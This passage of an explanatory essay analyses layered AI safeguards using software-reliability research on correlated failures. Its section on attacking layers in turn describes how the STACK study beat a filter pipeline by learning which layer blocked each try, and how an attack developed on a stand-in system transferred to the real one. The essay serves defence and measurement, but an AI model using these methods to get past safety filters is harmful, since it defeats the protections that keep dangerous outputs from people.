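| Every demand defeats 1% of programs | 0 | 10⁻⁴ |
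| One demand in ten defeats 10% of programs, the rest defeat none | 9×10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| One demand in 100 defeats every program, the rest defeat none | 9.9×10⁻³ | 10⁻² |

In the last row, both programs fail on the same 1% of demands, so using two such programs, or twenty, is no better than using one.

The middle row gives nearly the same result as a β of 10%, but the two models differ on the effect of adding a third program. Under the beta factor, the third program barely reduces the chance of a joint failure, while in the model used here it cuts that chance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. A β measured on two layers therefore can't be used to predict how three will perform. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation number could describe failures whose probability varies from input to input.

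Layers built by different methods can do better. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the difficulties for two such layers, the variance in the formula becomes their covariance, which can be negative. For example, a filter that misses only coded requests and one that misses only very long requests would never both fail on a short coded request. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, reports a similar result for bug-finding methods, whose combined value depends on how their failures are related as well as on how good each method is. This potential gain from using different methods is the best theoretical argument for layered safeguards, although an attacker can send a request that is both coded and long.

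### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a small anti-missile program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

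Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed together.

In the detailed results, one program from Virginia failed on 323 cases and one from Irvine failed on all of the same cases, like the pair in the last row of the table. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be about 0.3.

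The students had made the same mistakes without copying. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders. About half of the faults affected two or more programs.

Diversity still reduced the failure rate. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs with a majority vote, which is about 18 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been roughly 0.000001.

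Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students. The critics had called the experiment a casual classroom exercise with too little testing and too small a problem, and said that their own studies had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that none of the UCLA experiments had tested independence. They also argued that UCLA's latest specification, at 64 pages, dictated so much of the design that it left less room for diversity than their own short one.

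Knight and Leveson had the stronger case. A later NASA experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities and had one of their critics on its team. By Knight and Leveson's account, it also rejected independence. But these experiments relied on students and fairly small programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had tested. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* and found clear evidence that diversity brings some improvement, but no agreement on how much. Somebody has to assess the dependence in each system, which they describe as hard.

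### What AI safeguards have in common

Filters have one advantage over a majority vote: any single layer can stop an answer, so an attack succeeds only if every layer misses it. Swedish State Railways used two programs in a similar way for signalling around Gothenburg, turning the lights red whenever the programs disagreed.

Difficulty probably varies far more among attacks than among radar readings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of campaigns use plain requests, and that each of two filters misses 1 in 1,000 of these. The other 1% use a new disguise that gets past each filter 90% of the time. Each filter then has a PFD of about 1%. Even if the filters fail independently within each kind of request, both fail in 0.81% of campaigns, so adding the second filter prevents only about a fifth of the first one's failures. If the disguise spreads to 20% of campaigns, one filter fails in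 18% of them and the pair in 16%.

Several things make a disguise likely to work on more than one layer. Developers often build filters from language models, sometimes the same one the filters protect. Using a different model helps, but Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that leading models share much of their original training data, so their failures remain somewhat correlated. If the developer also trains the refusals and the filters on the same set of known jailbreaks, an attack outside that set is new to all of them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with N-version programming again because language models have made programs cheap to write. Extra filters are cheaper too, but filters that one model helped to create may all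 miss the same attacks.

The layers also share the prompt. The input filter and the model both read it, and it influences the answer that the output filter reads. A developer can weaken this link by showing the output filter only the answer, but the filter then has less information. In Anthropic's bounties, a single filter that read both the prompt and the answer did better than separate filters.

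Account bans depend on the other layers because the company bans people whose requests a filter or reviewer has flagged. Bans work well against someone who is flagged hundreds of times while searching for a jailbreak, but they do nothing about a finished jailbreak that no filter or reviewer flags.

Harmless requests blocked by mistake add up across layers. If four layers each block 0.1% of harmless requests, and rarely the same ones, together they block nearly 0.4%. When layers differ more, fewer attacks get past all of them, but more harmless requests are blocked by at least one.

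### Attacking the layers in turn

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested a layered system against an attacker who knows it has layers. The researchers, from FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, built an open copy of the kind of pipeline that large developers use. A small open model answered the requests, and an even smaller one filtered both the inputs and the outputs. They set the filters to block 15% of harmless requests. That rate is too high for most products, and it made the test easier for the defender.

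| Attack on a set of clearly dangerous requests | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Best ordinary method, not designed for layers | 0% |
| Layers attacked in turn, with knowledge of which layer blocked each try | 71% |
| Attack developed on a stand-in system and then used on the real one | 33% |

Only answers with the highest harmfulness score counted as successes, and an attack could use up to 40 rewordings of each request. The 0% result provides very little evidence about how the pipeline would perform against someone who attacks the layers one at a time, though a developer who saw only that result might have called the pipeline excellent.

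Suppose each of three layers fails on one try in 100. An attacker who must beat all three at once, and learns only whether the whole attempt worked, needs about a million tries on average. An attacker who can see which layer blocked an attempt, and can keep what already works, needs about 300, because the tries needed for each layer add instead of multiplying.

McKenzie and colleagues therefore mostly advise hiding that information. Refusals should look the same whichever layer produced them, and a request should go through every stage even after one has blocked it, so that response times don't reveal which stage blocked it. The attack that uses a stand-in system is harder to prevent. They recommend keeping filters and closely related models unavailable to the public, and making the filters differ from any public model, for example by training them on private data.

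The layers in this experiment provided some protection, since the staged attack succeeded less often than an ordinary attack on the same model with no filters. The pipeline was also weaker than a commercial one. Its output filter read only finished answers, and the stand-in attack would have failed against a filter that checks text as the model writes it. But McKenzie and colleagues also separately attacked components of the layered safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, two leading models of 2025, and found weaknesses.

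FAR.AI's later tests are more encouraging about layers. The only models on which it found no universal jailbreak in any domain come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had worked on layered defences for more than a year. Both companies also improved each layer, so the tests can't show how much of the protection came from layering. Timm and colleagues recommend independent input and output filters, along with monitors that read the model's private reasoning and its internal activity. They think internal activity is often harder to disguise than text.

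### Conditional probabilities instead of products

Probability theory has an exact formula that doesn't assume independence. For three layers,

chance that all fail = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given that 1 failed) × P(3 fails, given that 1 and 2 failed)

Suppose three safeguards each have a PFD of 1%, but the second misses 30% of the attacks that beat the first, and the third misses 60% of those that beat both. All three fail in 0.18% of campaigns. Multiplying the three PFDs gives one in a million, which is 1,800 times too low. If the developer knows nothing about those two conditional miss rates, it can only safely assume they are 100%, so it can claim no better PFD for the whole stack than that of its best layer.

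Bensalem and colleagues apply this rule to AI agents, which are models that act through software tools or machines. In their example, a care-home robot has three layers, which check its plan against instructions and policy, check whether it may act in its current surroundings, and control its movements. The layers work with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The robot is safe only if every layer works, so positive correlation between the layers makes it safer. The effect is the opposite for filters, because one working filter is enough to stop an answer.

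Multiplying the three layers' success rates, 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, gives a 78.7% chance of safe operation. If the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the second might work 94% of the time on the plans it receives and the third 96%. The chain rule then gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7%. If nothing is known about how the layers depend on each other, the guaranteed minimum is 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2, or 77%.

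Bensalem and colleagues call these inputs illustrative, and the inputs are inconsistent. A second exact formula, with separately chosen rates of joint failure, gives 82.6% for the same robot, but two exact formulas must agree if their inputs do. Their paper also includes a formula that adds the joint failures of each pair. They present this formula as a lower limit on safety, but it is an upper limit, and it gives 83.0%, which is above the exact 82.6%. The method is still right, but these errors show how easily a plausible calculation can overstate safety when nobody has measured the overlap in failures.

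### Measuring joint failure

To measure the overlap, a developer has to let every layer judge every test attack, even after another layer has blocked it, and record all the verdicts. A service that stops at the first block never learns what the later layers would have done. For attacks that the model refuses, the output filter has nothing to judge, so the developer needs a copy of the model without refusal training to supply the answers. The results for two filters and 10,000 attacks might look like this (with invented numbers):

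| | Second filter blocks | Second filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| First filter blocks | 9,830 | 70 |
| First filter misses | 70 | 30 |

Each filter misses 100 of 10,000 attacks, or 1%. But the second misses 30 of the 100 that get past the first, so the pair's failure rate is 0.3%, thirty times the 0.01% expected if the filters failed independently.

The chain rule also allows a smaller test. Red-teamers can collect 300 varied attacks that get past the first filter and try them on the second. If the second filter stops them all, its failure rate on such attacks is below 1% at 95% confidence, and the developer can multiply that by the first filter's PFD. The 300 attacks have to resemble those that get past the first filter in real use, which is the usual difficulty with the operational profile.

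Neither test covers an attacker who designs a prompt to get past the whole stack of safeguards. To test for that, a red team has to attack the complete service in stages, with as much information about each block as a customer would get.

### Layers that don't read the prompt

The surest way to avoid a shared weakness is to add a layer that works on different information. Sizewell B paired its computers with a hard-wired system that contained no software. The nearest equivalents for a chatbot are access controls and identity checks. Conventional code can refuse a dangerous capability to every account that isn't on an approved list, however the prompt is worded. This kind of layer fails for other reasons, such as a stolen password, a forged document or a dishonest employee at an approved organisation.

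Safeguards that fail for different reasons may still not fail independently, because one attacker may be good at both forging documents and writing jailbreaks. Suppose 10,000 campaigns a year face filters with a PFD of 10⁻³, so that ten succeed. Adding an identity check that turns away 90% of campaigns would cut this to one if the remaining 1,000 were typical. If the attackers who pass the check are more skilled than average and succeed four times as often, four campaigns still get through.

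Identity checks also make bans more effective, since a banned person can't simply open another account. Their main drawback is that they shut out people with harmless purposes who can't or don't want to prove who they are. A developer should count those people along with the requests its filters wrongly block.
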